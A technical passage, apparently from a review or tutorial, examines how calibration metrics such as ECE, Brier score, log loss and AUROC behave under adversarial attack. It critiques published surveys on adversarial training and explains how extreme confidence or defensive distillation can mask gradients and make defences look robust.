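Measuring accuracy is enough to expose C, but a subtler version of the trick leaves accuracy unchanged. Chidambaram and Ge (2024), in *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, estimated the accuracy of a vision transformer, a common type of image classifier, on 10,000 ImageNet images. They then used that estimate as the model's confidence on each of 40,000 test images and kept its predicted classes. ECE fell from 9.4% to 0.2%, compared with 2.6% after temperature scaling, and accuracy stayed at 85.1%. However, log loss worsened from 0.65 to 1.45,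 whereas temperature scaling improved it to 0.57. The Brier score also worsened, from 0.227 to 0.275.

Applying this replacement to B would give every prediction 50% confidence. Robust accuracy would remain 50% and the ECE would drop from 0.35 to zero, but confidence would no longer distinguish correct predictions from errors. This would look like an improvement in a paper that reported only robust accuracy and ECE. The full Brier score would rise from 0.38 to 0.72 if the other nine classes shared the remaining 50% equally.

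### Proper scores under attack

A scoring rule is strictly proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting the true probabilities. Log loss and the full Brier score are strictly proper, but the ECE is not. Chidambaram and Ge therefore recommend always reporting a proper score next to the ECE.

The true labels are the same for every classifier and every attack, so proper scores computed from all the class probabilities have a fixed reference point. With ten equally common classes, a forecast of 10% for each class gives a Brier score of 0.90 and a log loss of 2.30, which are C's scores. Any classifier that scores higher under attack, as A does, gives worse probabilities than one that doesn't use the image.

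The top-label Brier score has no such reference point, and it ranks C ahead of B. Emde and colleagues define it as the mean squared difference between confidence and correctness. It treats the confidence as a forecast of whether the classifier's own prediction is right. Lane describes a standard way to split a strictly proper score into three terms:

$$\text{score} = \text{reliability} - \text{resolution} + \text{uncertainty}$$

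Reliability measures the mismatch between forecasts and observed frequencies. Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate cases with different frequencies. Uncertainty is the score of a forecaster who always gives the overall frequency. Reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty is $0.125 - 0.25 + 0.25$ for B and $0 - 0 + 0.09$ for C.

C's advantage comes from the uncertainty term. This term normally depends only on the data, but here the forecast is of whether the classifier is correct, so the term equals $a(1-a)$, where $a$ is the classifier's accuracy. It is largest at 50% accuracy and zero at 0% accuracy. An attack that reduces a classifier's accuracy to zero can therefore improve its top-label Brier score. If C were wrong on all 1,000 images instead of 900, still with 10% confidence, its score would improve from 0.09 to 0.01. The top-label score is a fair way to compare two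 sets of confidences for the same predictions, such as those before and after temperature scaling, but a poor way to compare networks with different robust accuracy.

For B, the whole top-label score of 0.125 comes from reliability, since resolution and uncertainty cancel. Changing each confidence of 70% to 100% and each of 40% to zero would remove it completely, though the new numbers would no longer be softmax outputs. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) recommends measuring the percentage of a proper score that recalibration can remove. An engineer can't tell from an ECE of 10% how much recalibration would help. The percentage is hard to use under attack, however, because the engineer would have to recalibrate on attacked images and the next attacker may use a different method.

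B has a better full Brier score than C, however B distributes its remaining probability. The assumption that B gives the true class 30% on its errors affects only the margin between them. If B gave the true class only an equal share of the remainder, about 6.7%, its score would be 0.58. In the worst case, with no probability on the true class and the rest concentrated on as few wrong classes as possible, it would be 0.77, still below C's 0.90.

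Log loss is more sensitive to this assumption. B scores better on it only if the true class gets a probability above about 1.4% on the misclassified images, and PGD usually maximises log loss, which lowers this probability. Log loss also has no upper limit, and Lane warns that single data points can dominate it. If an attack reduced the true class's probability to $10^{-20}$ on 5% of the images, those images alone would add 2.3 to the average, as much as C's total log loss. The Brier score cannot exceed 2, so it is the steadier choice after an attack on log loss.

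Interpreting a Brier score requires knowing which formula the paper uses. Lane's version divides the sum over classes by the number of classes, which gives B a score of 0.038 and C a score of 0.09. C also scores 0.09 under the top-label formula, even though the two formulas rank B and C in opposite orders.

### Ranking right and wrong predictions

AUROC measures how well confidence separates correct predictions from errors, regardless of the actual confidence values, so it distinguishes B from C. Chidambaram and Ge note that it also exposes their constant-confidence trick, since identical confidences give an AUROC of 0.5. It suits systems that reject uncertain predictions, provided someone can set the rejection threshold on data like those the system will receive.

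AUROC depends only on how predictions rank by confidence, so a classifier with 99% confidence in its correct predictions and 98% in its errors has a perfect AUROC of 1. A hospital that used this classifier and trusted every diagnosis above 90% confidence would accept all the wrong ones. AUROC also becomes unreliable when an attack leaves few correct predictions, and it is undefined for A, which has none. As with the ECE, the tester has to state which images were used, because ranking correct predictions above wrong ones among attacked images is a different task from doing so in a mixture of attacked and unaltered images.

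### Bins and small samples

Bins of equal width often leave some ranges of confidence nearly empty. Accuracy in a bin with three images can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so its gap is weak evidence about the classifier. Adaptive binning avoids this by putting the same number of predictions in each bin, and Lane cites evidence that it reduces bias. But where there are few predictions, as *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) acknowledges, some bins become very wide and combine very different confidences.

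Adaptive binning doesn't fix the ECE in the three-classifier example. The ECE stays at 0.95 for A and 0 for C. With fifteen equal-count bins, one bin would contain both right and wrong predictions from B, which would lower B's ECE from 0.35 to about 0.33.

The number of bins can bias the ECE in either direction. With too few bins, overconfidence and underconfidence within a bin cancel, and the ECE comes out too low. Wenger and colleagues saw this with the usual 15 bins, because most of their networks' predictions fell into one or two of them, so they switched to 100. With too many bins, each contains few images, and chance differences between confidence and accuracy push the ECE up. *Calibration in One Go* (2026) lists bias first among the limitations of the ECE.

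Even a perfectly calibrated classifier has a positive ECE on a finite test set. Suppose its confidences are all near 50% and the tester uses 15 equal-count bins. With 10,000 images, each bin holds about 667, and chance alone produces an expected ECE of about 0.015. With 1,000 images, the figure is about 0.05. Attacks take a lot of computation, so researchers often test on a subset. Emde and colleagues, for example, used 500 ImageNet images in some of their experiments. ECE would be higher on 1,000 attacked images than on 10,000 unaltered ones even if the attack did not affect calibration.

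The ECE is also discontinuous, since a tiny change in confidence can move a prediction into another bin. *How Flawed Is ECE?* (2024) argues that this rarely matters in practice. It removes the discontinuities by adding noise to the logits and finds that the results barely differ from those of ordinary binning. It suggests that data and training already contain enough noise to keep classifiers away from the problematic cases. This is a fair defence of the ECE for ordinary test sets, but it is less reassuring under attack, because adversarial perturbations are not random noise and an attacker who knows the bins could aim for their edges. It also doesn't answer the objection based on C, whose ECE would be close to zero with any reasonable method of estimation.

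### What to report

Robust accuracy has to be reported first, along with the attack, budget and population, because a calibration figure can't be interpreted without it. Hesse and colleagues treat calibration error and accuracy under attack as separate qualities. That is enough to rank networks on each, but it doesn't show whether confidence remains reliable once an attack has changed some of the predicted labels.

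Mean confidence on correct and on wrong predictions should come next. Together with accuracy, these two numbers give both bounds on the ECE and the direction of the error, which the ECE doesn't show. For B, mean confidence (55%) is only five points above accuracy, even though the ECE is 0.35. Grabinski and colleagues plot the two means against each other, with one point per network and a shaded region for networks that are more confident when wrong. The plot shows accuracy separately, by colour, so failing more often doesn't in itself improve a network's position.

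The full Brier score covers the probabilities of all the classes, and AUROC shows whether a user could filter out the errors. If the ECE is reported too, readers also need the number and type of bins and the number of images. Lane describes estimating the ECE's uncertainty by bootstrapping, in which the tester repeatedly resamples the existing predictions with replacement and recalculates the ECE each time. This captures the variation between test images but not the randomness of the attack. To measure that, the tester has to rerun PGD from new starting points.

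A reliability diagram can show where confidence and accuracy diverge. Lane advises placing each marker at the mean confidence of its bin, because the bin's centre can mislead when predictions cluster at one end. The diagram doesn't show how many predictions each bin holds, but a histogram of the confidences below it does.

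## Whether adversarial training improves calibration

Two large surveys disagree about whether adversarial training improves calibration. In 2022, Grabinski and colleagues compared 71 robust networks with counterparts given standard training and found the robust ones less overconfident. In 2025, Hesse and colleagues found no significant correlation between robustness and calibration across 326 ImageNet classifiers, and a weak trend towards worse calibration after adversarial training. The surveys measured different things, and some of the published calibration errors can't be right as labelled.

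### Robust networks and their standard counterparts

Grabinski and colleagues took 71 robust networks from the $\ell_\infty$ ranking of RobustBench. Of these, 49 classify CIFAR-10 images and the others classify CIFAR-100 or ImageNet images. For each CIFAR architecture, they also trained a network on unaltered images only. They then compared the networks' confidence on unaltered test images, under PGD and under Square Attack.

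On CIFAR-10, the standard networks were highly confident in both their correct and incorrect predictions. The robust networks were less confident overall, and even on unaltered images they tended to show a larger gap between their average confidence in correct and incorrect predictions. Square Attack hardly changed the robust networks' mean confidence, while that of the standard networks fluctuated widely. The ImageNet results were similar, but they covered only five robust networks, and Grabinski and colleagues declined to generalise from them.

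The two networks in a pair differ in more than adversarial training. Some of the robust networks were trained with extra data, which none of the standard ones had. Architecture also affects confidence. Two of the robust CIFAR-10 networks were much less confident than the rest. One normalises its features and the weights of its last layer, and the other is an ensemble of three pretrained networks. Their standard counterparts were also much less confident than other standard networks, so the design must explain at least part of the low confidence.

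Grabinski and colleagues also report the mean expected calibration error (ECE) of each group:

| Networks | Unaltered images | PGD | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| CIFAR-10, robust | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| CIFAR-100, standard | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| CIFAR-100, robust | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.21 |

The standard networks' calibration error on unaltered CIFAR-10 images is far too high, so the CIFAR-10 rows are weaker evidence for adversarial training than they seem. In those rows, the adversarially trained networks have less than a third of that error.

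### A check on the published errors

Confidence cannot exceed 100%, so a network that is overconfident in every bin has an ECE of at most one minus its accuracy. If the ECE is higher than that, the network must be underconfident in at least one bin.

The standard CIFAR-10 networks classify between 76% and 96% of unaltered images correctly, averaging 92%, so overconfidence could account for an average ECE of at most 0.08. By the upper bound from the previous section, an average ECE of 0.67 would require a mean confidence of about 35% or less on correct predictions. Grabinski and colleagues describe the same networks as highly confident in all their predictions, so 0.67 cannot be their ordinary ECE. The value for Square Attack has the same problem. A workshop version of the paper shows the standard networks keeping roughly 65% to 80% accuracy under that attack, which limits the contribution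 of overconfidence to about 0.35.

A different formula probably doesn't explain the discrepancy. The paper defines a family of calibration errors that raise each gap to a power $p$, average the results and take the $p$-th root. The ordinary ECE has $p = 1$. With $p = 2$, a network with 95% accuracy and 99% mean confidence on its correct predictions could have an error of at most about 0.24. An error of 0.67 would require a power above seven.

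Another possibility is a mix-up with mean confidence on wrong predictions, which the paper calls overconfidence, but this fits only the standard networks. A mean of 67% would be unremarkable for them, and under PGD the two measures nearly coincide anyway because these networks get almost everything wrong. The robust networks' mean confidence on their errors would be 19%, close to the 10% minimum for ten classes, yet Grabinski and colleagues single out only two robust networks as unusually unconfident. The cause of the discrepancy remains unclear.

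The CIFAR-100 figures are possible, but they don't support their caption in the paper's supplement, which describes the robust networks' ECE as significantly lower on all samples. Under PGD, the robust networks' ECE is slightly higher, at 0.231 against 0.216. On unaltered images, the difference is 0.01, with standard deviations of 0.13 and 0.17. The main text is more cautious and calls the metric unreliable at these accuracies.

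These figures also suggest that the standard CIFAR-100 networks were unusual. They classified about 10% of the PGD-perturbed images correctly. Since the ECE is at least the difference between mean confidence and accuracy, an ECE of 0.216 means their mean confidence was at most about 32%. That is hard to reconcile with another caption in the supplement, which describes them as highly confident in their false predictions under PGD. On unaltered images their accuracy was about 73%, so overconfidence alone could produce an ECE of at most about 0.27. Their ECE was 0.31, so at least some of them were partly underconfident, whereas standard networks are usually overconfident. The training recipe may be responsible. It used a weight decay of 0.01, which is a strong penalty on large weights, and Guo and colleagues found that stronger weight decay went with less miscalibration.

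The CIFAR-10 comparison under PGD is more credible, at least in its direction. A standard network that gets nearly every image wrong with high confidence must have a large ECE. The robust networks average 57% accuracy under AutoAttack, and at that accuracy overconfidence alone could not push their ECE much above 0.43. Much of their calibration advantage under attack could come from higher accuracy.

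### Telling right from wrong under attack

AUROC needs no bins and avoids these problems. Grabinski and colleagues report it for two architectures, an 18-layer ResNet and a wide 28-layer ResNet, with two robust versions of each:

| Network | Unaltered images | PGD | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, standard | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.83 |
| ResNet-18, robust | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| ResNet-18, robust, modified downsampling | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
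| Wide ResNet, standard | 0.93 | 0.28 | 0.91 |
| Wide ResNet, robust | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Wide ResNet, robust, learnable activation | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

The standard ResNet's AUROC of 0.09 under PGD means that when one of its errors is paired with one of its correct predictions, the error has the higher confidence about 91% of the time. Trusting its most confident answers would therefore give worse results than ignoring its confidence. The robust versions have AUROCs above 0.95. On unaltered images, however, confidence separates correct predictions from errors slightly less well in all four robust networks than in the standard network of the same type.

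Oddly, the robust networks' confidence separates correct predictions from errors better under PGD than on unaltered images. The attack's stopping rule could produce this pattern. Suppose an attack can lower the margin of a robust two-class network by exactly 1, and ten images have margins of 0.1, 0.3 and so on up to 1.9. If PGD uses the whole budget, five images are misclassified, with margins from −0.9 to −0.1, and the other five stay correct, with margins from 0.1 to 0.9. Confidence depends only on the size of the margin, so the errors have the same five confidences as the correct predictions, and the AUROC is 0.5. If the attack instead takes tiny steps and stops as soon as each image is misclassified, every error has a margin just below zero and therefore lower confidence than every correct prediction, so the AUROC is 1.

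Square Attack stops when the label flips. If Grabinski and colleagues' implementation of PGD did too, the robust networks' high AUROC values would partly reflect that rule. The close match between these networks' PGD and Square Attack values fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, because a full-length attack could also produce a high AUROC if the images that resisted it had very high confidence to begin with. The standard networks' low values don't rule out early stopping, since one step of PGD can change an undefended network's logits so much that its first error already has high confidence. Running PGD again for a fixed number of steps would show how much of the difference between the robust and standard networks comes from training.

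Under Square Attack, the standard networks' AUROC is much closer to the robust networks'. Grabinski and colleagues suspect that robust networks overfit to the gradient-based attacks they trained on, and they write that "adversarially trained models are not better calibrated in general", only less overconfident. A simpler explanation for the standard networks' good results may be that the attack was weak, for example because it used few queries. These networks kept 65% to 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10, whereas on ImageNet, Square Attack with a budget of 4/255 reduced a standard ResNet-50's accuracy from 76% to 11%.

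### Corrupted images

Better evidence for adversarial training comes from images that no attacker has touched. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, tested 18-layer ResNets on images with 15 kinds of synthetic damage, such as noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression, at five levels of severity. They used CIFAR-10 and a 100-class subset of ImageNet. For each dataset and norm, they selected the training budget that gave the best accuracy on corrupted images:

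| Training | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy, corrupted | ECE, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 95.1% | 74.6% | 16.6% |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ adversarial | 93.3% | 82.7% | 10.8% |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ adversarial | 93.6% | 83.4% | 10.5% |
| ImageNet-100, standard | 86.6% | 47.5% | 10.0% |
| ImageNet-100, $\ell_\infty$ adversarial | 86.5% | 47.7% | 12.4% |
| ImageNet-100, $\ell_2$ adversarial | 86.3% | 48.4% | 9.4% |

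On CIFAR-10, both kinds of adversarial training cut the ECE by about a third. Temperature scaling did not remove the difference. Kireev and colleagues chose each network's temperature using unaltered images, and the ECE on corrupted images fell to 11.3% for the standard network and 5.8% for the $\ell_2$ adversarially trained network.

Most of this gain may come from higher accuracy. When a network is overconfident in every bin, its mean confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. If this was true of both CIFAR-10 networks, their mean confidence on corrupted images was 91.2% with standard training and 93.9% with $\ell_2$ training. Adversarial training would then have made the network slightly more confident, and its calibration would have improved because it was right much more often. The ImageNet-100 results fit this reading. Accuracy on corrupted images hardly changed there, and the ECE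 improved slightly with $\ell_2$ training but worsened with $\ell_\infty$ training.

These networks also differ from the ones on RobustBench. Kireev and colleagues trained with small budgets and a single-step attack. The best CIFAR-10 budgets were 1/255 for $\ell_\infty$ and 0.1 for $\ell_2$, compared with 8/255 and 0.5 on RobustBench. Raising the $\ell_\infty$ budget further reduced the ECE on corrupted images, but it also reduced accuracy. At 8/255, accuracy on these images was 73.8%, slightly below that of the standard network, so lower confidence must explain the better ECE. Kireev and colleagues had expected this, since uniform probabilities give an ECE of zero.

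Lower confidence improves calibration on corrupted images, because networks classify them correctly less often than unaltered ones. On unaltered images, the same drop in confidence could make calibration worse.

### The ImageNet survey

Hesse and colleagues measured calibration only on unaltered ImageNet images, so their results don't show how well calibrated the models are under attack. They report the geometric mean of the ordinary ECE, computed with 15 bins, and the adaptive calibration error. The adaptive error compares confidence with accuracy separately for each of the 1,000 classes, in ranges that adapt to the predictions, and averages the gaps. With so many classes, most class probabilities are close to zero, so the adaptive error can be tiny and lower the geometric mean. A reported error of 0.0056 therefore doesn't mean an ECE of 0.56%.

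Hesse and colleagues compared 11 adversarially trained networks with standard versions of similar design. The robust group's combined error was about a fifth higher (0.0068 versus 0.0056), with a p-value between 0.1 and 0.2. This p-value slightly overstates the evidence, because the standard group has only nine distinct networks, two of which are counted twice to match the robust group. They call the result a trend in the main text but write in an appendix that adversarial training impairs calibration, which is a stronger claim than this comparison can support.

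In the same appendix, Hesse and colleagues tried to reproduce the earlier finding. For three ResNets like those Grabinski and colleagues used on ImageNet, they obtained a mean ECE of 0.272 with standard training and 0.088 with adversarial training. They concluded that the earlier result holds for a narrow group of networks but disappears in a more diverse one.

The three-network average of 0.272 is hard to reconcile with the same table's mean ECE of 0.040 for five standard ResNets with 18 to 152 layers. The three networks are an 18-layer ResNet, a 50-layer ResNet and a wide 50-layer ResNet. If the first two are the same networks as in the group of five, their ECEs add up to at most 0.20, so the wide network would need an ECE of at least 0.62 to bring the average to 0.272. Overconfidence alone could produce an ECE that high only if the network misclassified at least 62% of images, which would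 be extraordinary for a standard ImageNet classifier. Either the wide network was severely underconfident or one of the averages is wrong. Either way, the result would not show that adversarial training cures overconfidence.

The correlation across all 326 networks is also limited because it mostly compares undefended networks with one another. Most of the networks had no adversarial training, and nearly all the non-robust ones fall below 10% accuracy under AutoAttack. The robustness score, which combines accuracy under FGSM and PGD, can also overstate robustness. A 600-epoch training recipe with no adversarial component raised the score from 0.12 to 0.47 and lowered the calibration error, but the corresponding score under AutoAttack was only 0.05. Networks like these can weaken or distort a correlation between robustness and calibration, but they provide no evidence about adversarial training.

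### One confidence for two accuracies

The surveys would be easier to reconcile if adversarial training made networks underconfident on unaltered images and better calibrated on attacked ones. There is a plausible reason to expect this, but none of these studies tested it directly.

Adversarial training applies log loss to attacked images, which the network often misclassifies. Because log loss is a strictly proper score, this should push the network's confidence towards its accuracy under attack. In the standard form of adversarial training, the network trains only on attacked images, so its confidence on unaltered images depends on what carries over.

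Much does carry over, because robust networks respond weakly to small changes in the input. Wu and colleagues observed that a robust network gives similar outputs for an image and its attacked version. *Towards Understanding the Generative Capability of Adversarially Robust Classifiers* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2021) describes a related effect in terms of energy, defined for each class as the negative of its logit. During adversarial training, the attack finds nearby images where the true class has high energy, and the weight update then lowers the energy there. When Zhu and colleagues moved a CIFAR-10 image in two random directions and plotted the energy, the surface was flatter for the adversarially trained network than for the standard one. Moving an image in random directions is a much milder test than PGD. Confidence also depends on the differences between logits, so the plot illustrates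 the mechanism but doesn't measure calibration.

Accuracy can fall sharply even when a network's outputs change only slightly. If a network gives an image of a cat a 55% probability of being a cat and 45% of being a dog, an attack that shifts ten percentage points from cat to dog makes the label wrong but leaves the confidence at 55%. If this happens on many images, accuracy falls while mean confidence stays the same.

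The 49 robust CIFAR-10 networks that Grabinski and colleagues studied average 87% accuracy on unaltered images and 57% under AutoAttack. If a network with these two accuracies had the same confidence in every prediction, its ECE would depend on that confidence as follows:

| Confidence in every prediction | ECE on unaltered images | ECE on attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| 57% | 0.30 | 0 |
| 72% | 0.15 | 0.15 |
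| 87% | 0 | 0.30 |

The two errors always add up to at least 0.30. Real confidences vary between images, but a similar limit applies. Let $a$ and $c$ be accuracy and mean confidence on unaltered images, and $a'$ and $c'$ the same quantities under attack. The lower bound on the ECE then gives

$$\text{ECE}_{\text{unaltered}} + \text{ECE}_{\text{attacked}} \;\ge\; (a - c) + (c' - a') \;=\; (a - a') - (c - c').$$

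If accuracy drops by 30 points under attack, calibration error can be zero on both clean and attacked inputs only if mean confidence also drops by 30 points. Attacks would therefore have to make the network less confident on average, which is in tension with training it to give stable outputs.

If mean confidence stays about the same under attack, temperature scaling can't calibrate the network on both unaltered and attacked images. A temperature chosen on unaltered images raises mean confidence towards 87%, which makes the network overconfident under attack, while one chosen on attacked images leaves it underconfident on unaltered ones. For a mixture, the right temperature depends on the share of attacked inputs, which the attacker controls and has no reason to keep constant. With half the inputs attacked, for example, accuracy would be 72%, so mean confidence would also need to be 72%.

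The ImageNet trend that Hesse and colleagues found is compatible with this account, but their calibration measure doesn't distinguish underconfidence from overconfidence. Grabinski and colleagues provide more suggestive evidence on CIFAR-10, where they report an ECE of 0.19 for robust networks on unaltered images. At 87% accuracy, overconfidence could account for at most 0.13 of that, so some of these networks must be underconfident if the figure is an ordinary ECE. This evidence is weak, however, because the same table gives an impossible value for the standard networks.

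The robust networks in the CIFAR-10 table have an ECE of 0.27 under PGD and 0.19 without an attack. This goes against the simplest version of the argument. If training fitted confidence to accuracy under attack, ECE should be lower on attacked images than on unaltered ones. The table may be wrong here too. Or networks may classify attacked training images better than attacked test images, so the confidence they learn in training is too high for the test set. Even if the mechanism is real, it doesn't guarantee good calibration under attack.

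### Lower confidence in errors

The best-supported finding is that adversarially trained CIFAR networks have lower confidence in their wrong predictions. This is useful, but raising the softmax temperature of any network has the same effect, and it also lowers confidence in correct predictions. In a hospital that accepts diagnoses above 90% confidence, raising the temperature would let fewer wrong diagnoses through, but doctors would have to review more correct ones.

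A network can therefore be less overconfident in its errors and still have worse calibration. Consider two invented networks on unaltered images:

| | Standard | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95% | 87% |
| Mean confidence when right | 99% | 60% |
| Mean confidence when wrong | 75% | 40% |
| Overall mean confidence | 97.8% | 57.4% |
| Lowest possible ECE | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| Highest possible ECE | 0.05 | 0.40 |

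The robust network's errors are much less confident, but its ECE is at least six times as large. If PGD reduces the standard network's accuracy to zero and leaves it with 95% confidence, its ECE would rise to 0.95. If the robust network keeps 57% accuracy and its mean confidence of 57.4% under the same attack, its ECE could be close to zero because the two figures almost match. It can't exceed 0.49 if the network is on average at least as confident when it is right as when it is wrong.

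Which network's confidence is more trustworthy therefore depends on the inputs. Lowering the temperature can correct much of the robust network's underconfidence on unaltered images, but it also makes the network more confident in the errors an attacker causes.

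## When extreme confidence makes a defence look robust

Lowering a network's temperature raises its confidence without changing its predictions, and this can stop PGD from working. PGD follows the gradient of the loss. When confidence is extreme, the loss is so close to zero that the computer may round its gradient to zero. The attack then fails, and the tester records high robust accuracy for a network that a slightly different attack could fool. This is a form of gradient masking, in which adversarial inputs exist but an attacker can't find them by following the gradient.

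### How rounding stops the attack

Take a two-class network and let $m$ be its margin, the logit of the true class minus the other logit. At temperature $T$, the log loss is $\log(1 + e^{-m/T})$, and its derivative with respect to the margin has the size

$$\left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial m}\right| = \frac{1}{T} \cdot \frac{1}{1 + e^{m/T}}.$$

The gradient for each pixel is this number multiplied by the pixel's effect on the margin. For an image with a margin of 12, three temperatures give:

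| Temperature | Margin after scaling | Confidence | Size of the derivative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.2 | 76.9% | 0.023 |
| 1 | 12 | 99.9994% | 0.000006 |
| 0.1 | 120 | 100% after rounding | $8 \times 10^{-52}$ |

The derivative at temperature 1 is tiny but usable, because PGD under the $\ell_\infty$ norm uses only the sign of each pixel's gradient. At temperature 0.1, the calculation involves $e^{-120}$, or about $10^{-52}$. This is smaller than the smallest positive number in the usual 32-bit format, about $10^{-45}$, so the computer stores zero. The loss and the gradient are then both zero, and PGD stays at its random starting point.

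Suppose some perturbation within the budget lowers the original margin by 15. At temperature 1, PGD can find it and cause an error by pushing the margin from 12 to −3. At temperature 0.1, the same perturbation still causes an error, with a scaled margin of −30, but PGD never finds it. Temperature never changes the predicted class, so the network's true robust accuracy is unchanged and only the measured value has risen.

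As the classifier's confidence grows, PGD weakens before it stops completely. Croce and Hein split the gradient of the loss into two parts. One pushes the logit of the true class down, weighted by one minus that class's probability. The other pushes the logits of the wrong classes up, each weighted by its own probability. In 32-bit arithmetic, the probability of the true class rounds to exactly 1 once the margin exceeds about 17, so the downward push disappears. The upward push lasts until the margin reaches about 103. Between these margins, the gradient still raises the logits of the wrong classes but no longer lowers the logit of the true class.

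Croce and Hein showed the effect on a published CIFAR-10 network that was 81.3% accurate on unaltered images. Almost every entry of its gradient was zero, and their cross-entropy attack left its accuracy at 79.7%. AutoAttack reduced this to 40.2%, so the network had some real robustness, but about half of what the cross-entropy attack suggested. Just dividing the logits by a constant before computing the loss made PGD's estimate much more accurate.

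### Defensive distillation

The best-known defence of this kind is defensive distillation, which Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, proposed before PGD became the standard test. It works as follows:

1. The engineer trains a first network with a high softmax temperature, such as 100.
2. That network labels the training images with its probabilities at the same temperature. These soft labels might give a handwritten 7 an 80% chance of being a 7 and a 20% chance of being a 1.
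3. The engineer trains a second network of the same size on the soft labels, again at temperature 100.
4. In use, the second network runs at temperature 1.

On one network, defensive distillation cut the attack's success rate from 95% to less than 0.5%. Papernot and colleagues explained that distillation had reduced the gradients used in the attack by a factor of $10^{30}$. Papernot and McDaniel (2016) reported in a follow-up, *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, that the defence also withstood the fast gradient sign method (FGSM).

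In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) showed that the small gradients came from the change of temperature. During training, the network divides its logits by 100, so it learns to make them about 100 times larger. When the temperature is then set to 1, these large logits enter the softmax undivided. The absolute values of the ten logits summed to 5.8 on average in an ordinary MNIST network and 482 in the distilled one.

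The original attack changes a few pixels at a time, choosing those with the most influence on the target class. Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by the temperature before computing that influence, and made two smaller changes. These changes raised the attack's success rate on the distilled network from 0.45% to 96.4%. Against an ordinary network, the modified attack succeeded on 86% of images, so distillation had not made the network harder to fool. Carlini and Wagner note that this comparison is not entirely fair, because they had adapted the attack to distilled networks.

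Their longer paper, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), introduced attacks that work directly on the logits and succeeded on every MNIST and CIFAR-10 image they tried. The older attack's success rate on MNIST had fallen from 91% at temperature 1 to 24% at temperature 5 and 0.5% at temperature 100. With the new $\ell_2$ attack, temperature had almost no correlation (−0.05) with the size of the perturbation needed. Distillation may still have had a small real effect, since the average $\ell_2$ perturbation on CIFAR-10 grew from 0.33 to 0.60.

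Rounding doesn't fully explain why FGSM also failed on distilled networks. It failed at first because the gradients were zero, but it continued to fail after Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by the temperature, and they could not explain why. FGSM takes one large step, so it may have failed for reasons unrelated to vanishing gradients. *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) accepts that attackers can evade the original method and proposes a variant.

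In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner named a wider family of such failures "obfuscated gradients". Some defences include steps that have no useful derivative, some add randomness, and others make gradients vanish or explode. In *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence*, Galloway, Taylor and Moussa (2018) explain that an attacker can counter randomness by averaging the gradient over several passes through the network, and can handle a step without a useful derivative by substituting a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. They report that among defences without a mathematical guarantee, only Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training had lived up to its white-box claims by the time of a major 2018 conference.

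### Overconfident text classifiers

Language researchers later found the same problem. In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) studied classifiers that label short texts. Their main experiments used DeBERTa, a language model with about 110 million parameters, to classify Rotten Tomatoes film reviews as positive or negative. Three of their four attacks (BAE, TextFooler and PWWS) replace words, and the fourth, DeepWordBug, alters characters, so none of their tests ran PGD on pixels.

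Raina and colleagues made two copies of an ordinary trained classifier, changing only the temperature at test time. One was extremely overconfident, with an average confidence of 99.98% on unaltered reviews, and the other extremely underconfident, at 50.00007%, just above the minimum for two classes. The original and both copies agree on the label of every review, so they have the same accuracy on unaltered reviews (89.0%) and the same true robustness.

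To get around the extreme confidence, the attacker chooses a new temperature, builds the altered texts against the rescaled classifier, and then submits them to the original. Raina and colleagues tried two ways of choosing it. "Recalibrated" means ordinary temperature scaling on held-out reviews. "Optimised" means a search for the temperature at which DeepWordBug does the most damage to held-out reviews. The table shows accuracy under each attack:

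| Classifier | Attacker's temperature | BAE | TextFooler | PWWS | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | unchanged | 31.4% | 17.8% | 20.4% | 20.1% |
| Overconfident | unchanged | 37.7% | 54.4% | 59.3% | 65.6% |
| Overconfident | recalibrated | 31.4% | 17.8% | 20.5% | 21.6% |
| Overconfident | optimised | 31.4% | 17.8% | 20.9% | 21.1% |
| Underconfident | unchanged | 31.2% | 21.0% | 25.2% | 32.2% |
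| Underconfident | recalibrated | 31.5% | 21.9% | 27.6% | 31.5% |
| Underconfident | optimised | 31.4% | 17.8% | 20.9% | 22.0% |

The overconfident copy seems about three times as robust as the original under TextFooler, and recalibration removes the whole gain. Under DeepWordBug, a gap of one or two points remains, which is about the size of the variation between training runs.

TextFooler and PWWS rank the words in a text by their influence on the classifier's output and attack the most influential first. Raina and colleagues found that the rankings for the original and the overconfident copy had an average correlation of only about 0.3, probably because of rounding. When the probability of the predicted class rounds to 100% with or without a word, the attacker can't tell whether that word matters. Without rounding, a two-class ranking by the drop in probability would be the same at every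 temperature, because the probability of the predicted class always rises with the margin.

A failed attack also makes calibration look better than it is. Under PWWS, the overconfident copy had a mean confidence of 99.95% and an accuracy of 59.3%, so its ECE was about 0.41. The recalibrated attack lowered accuracy to 20.5%, which would raise the ECE to about 0.79 if confidence stayed close to 100%. In that case, a tester who used only the standard attack would underestimate the calibration error by almost half.

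### How overconfidence arises by accident

This can happen without anyone deliberately changing the temperature. Raina and colleagues found the problem while testing DDi-AT, an adversarial training method that combines the gradients from several perturbations of each input. The classifier had 56.5% accuracy under TextFooler, but its average confidence was 99.97%. After recalibration, accuracy fell to 18.4%, almost the same as with standard training.

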